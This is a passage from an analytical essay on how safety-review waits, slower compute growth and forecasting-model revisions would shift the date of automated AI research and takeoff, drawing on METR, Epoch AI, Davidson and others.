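| Internal-use delay | First use, if a rival is 49 days behind and doesn't wait | First use, if no rival is close or all of them wait as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | 2 to 8 July 2028 | 2 to 8 July 2028 |
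| 2 to 8 weeks | 15 July to 19 August 2028 | 15 July to 26 August 2028 |
| 3 to 6 months | 19 August 2028 | 1 October 2028 to 1 January 2029 |

Lifland's date would move by the same number of days. The delays in the table are probably too long, because the three cases were for a complete AI researcher, and a lab might take less time to review a system that only writes code.

Even the full six months would move Kokotajlo's median only about a third of the way back to his previous one, and 49 days would move it about a tenth of the way. He and Lifland use the same model, and their forecasts still differ by two years.

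### Revisions and sensitive assumptions

Changes to the forecasting model have moved the dates further. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model. A large part of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it can do all the coding. With a smaller speedup, a wait before internal use would also delay progress less.

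A single assumption can shift a forecast even more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures model for relying too heavily on time horizons. One number in that model determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. According to METR, changing this number could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and time horizons are too poorly defined to settle its value.

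The 21-year gap probably overstates the uncertainty in the current version. The AI Futures Project has since added the method based on coding uplift, which depends much less on this number. It reports that all three methods give quite similar dates, and finds this agreement somewhat encouraging but remains very uncertain.

A less dramatic disagreement, over how fast time horizons are growing now, also outweighs most plausible waits. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how long AI will take to get from a 12-hour time horizon to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The number of doublings needed is

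log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8

In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which gives a forecast of 338 days. Anthropic's estimate of about four months (122 days) gives 463 days. The two forecasts are 125 days apart, more than twice the rival's 49-day limit in the table. The gap grows with each doubling, so it would be wider for a year-long time horizon.

A forecaster who is confident of a 49-day delay should add 49 days, even to a forecast that could be wrong by years. An error in the doubling time could make the forecast too early or too late, but a new waiting period that it leaves out can only make it too early. The corrected forecast would be hard to tell from the old one, though, and new evidence would probably move it by more than 49 days within a few months.

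### Slower growth in computing power

A shortage of computing power could also delay AI, and estimates of that delay are much larger than those for safety work. Epoch AI looked at lead times, the time between planning a new AI project and deploying the result. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a lab's computing power adds about a year to the lead time. As lead times grow, investors wait longer to see whether one expansion has paid off before they fund the next.

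OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power when Epoch made the estimate in 2025, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch expects the longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

A five-year delay to a cluster would delay AI by less than five years, because labs can keep enlarging their training runs for a year or two by giving them a bigger share of the chips they have, and some projects go much faster than usual. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch also isn't sure how large the effect is. Near the end of the article, it uses eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and says four months is plausible. Investors may also have become bolder since then, given that Anthropic alone now has more than $180 billion in commitments for computing power.

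*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing power would affect AI's abilities. In its model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on algorithms, which improve through experiments that also need computing power. Time horizons and computing power had both grown at steady rates since 2019. From this, the researchers derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so if computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

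Whitfill and colleagues checked one prediction of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family have the same algorithms but were trained with different amounts of computing power. The time horizon rose with computing power roughly as the theory predicts, though the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

They then applied the theory to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029, and at an 80% success rate seven years later than the trend implies. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

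Those delays are many times longer than any likely safety review, but they may not apply to the first automated research worker. Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI labour can't make up for a shortage of chips, but in a software intelligence explosion it would have to. They also started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months. If it doubles every four months, AI with a time horizon of only 12 hours at the end of 2026 would reach a month by about April 2028. The slowdown would barely have begun by then, so a shortage of computing power would hardly delay the first automated research worker.

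### When the delay matters more

The same delay is a larger share of a shorter timeline. At the end of 2026, Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median is about 18 months away, so a 49-day delay is 9% of the remaining time. Erdil's 2023 forecast put the median in the 2060s, so 49 days is less than half a per cent of the time left. Someone who expects an automated research worker within a year has good reason to ask whether the lab will hold it back for a week or for six months.

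The wait also matters more if takeoff is fast. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) gives about a 10% chance of a takeoff in under three months and about a 25% chance of one in under a year. A single 90-day hold could last as long as the fastest of these takeoffs. The table compares two waits with the median doubling times for AI software in Davidson's simulations.

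| Time before AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | Software doubles every | 14-day wait, as a share of one doubling | 90-day wait, as a share of one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 years | 1% | 8% |
| 5 years | 2.4 years | 2% | 10% |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 3% | 21% |
| 1 year | 0.2 years | 19% | 123% |

The percentages overstate the progress a lab would lose, because its researchers still have the previous model. Davidson's early doubling times also look slow now, since algorithms seem to have been tripling in efficiency each year. But the sharp change in the final year matters most, and he expects the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less. A forecaster could reasonably ignore a 14-day rule when dating the start of takeoff but still have to include it when estimating how long takeoff lasts.

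It also matters whether a forecast is about what AI can do or how much people use it. Davidson expected about 3 years between AI that could do 20% of the economy's tasks and AI that could do all of them. He thought people would take about 10 years to go from using AI for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%, provided the AI had the aims its developers intended. Use lags behind ability because new technologies spread slowly, workers and companies resist being replaced, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil similarly expected that even if perfect digital copies of a productive person existed, there would be a delay of a few years, perhaps a decade, because people wouldn't start using them immediately.

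Forecasts of the economic date are therefore the most likely to need a correction for delay. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* measures economic takeoff by, for example, how long annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. He warns that his measures of AI's impact leave out various possible delays. A reader may have to add several years to the model's date for explosive growth. Safety review before public release would account for months of those years at most, unless each generation of models has to learn from public use before a lab can build the next.

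Some of those months might not delay the economic transformation at all. Davidson suggests that labs may prefer improving AI to selling it, and then deploy superhuman systems very quickly once further research brings them little benefit. If so, releasing an earlier model six months late would have little effect on when the economy changes. A delay before internal use would matter more, because it would postpone the superhuman systems.
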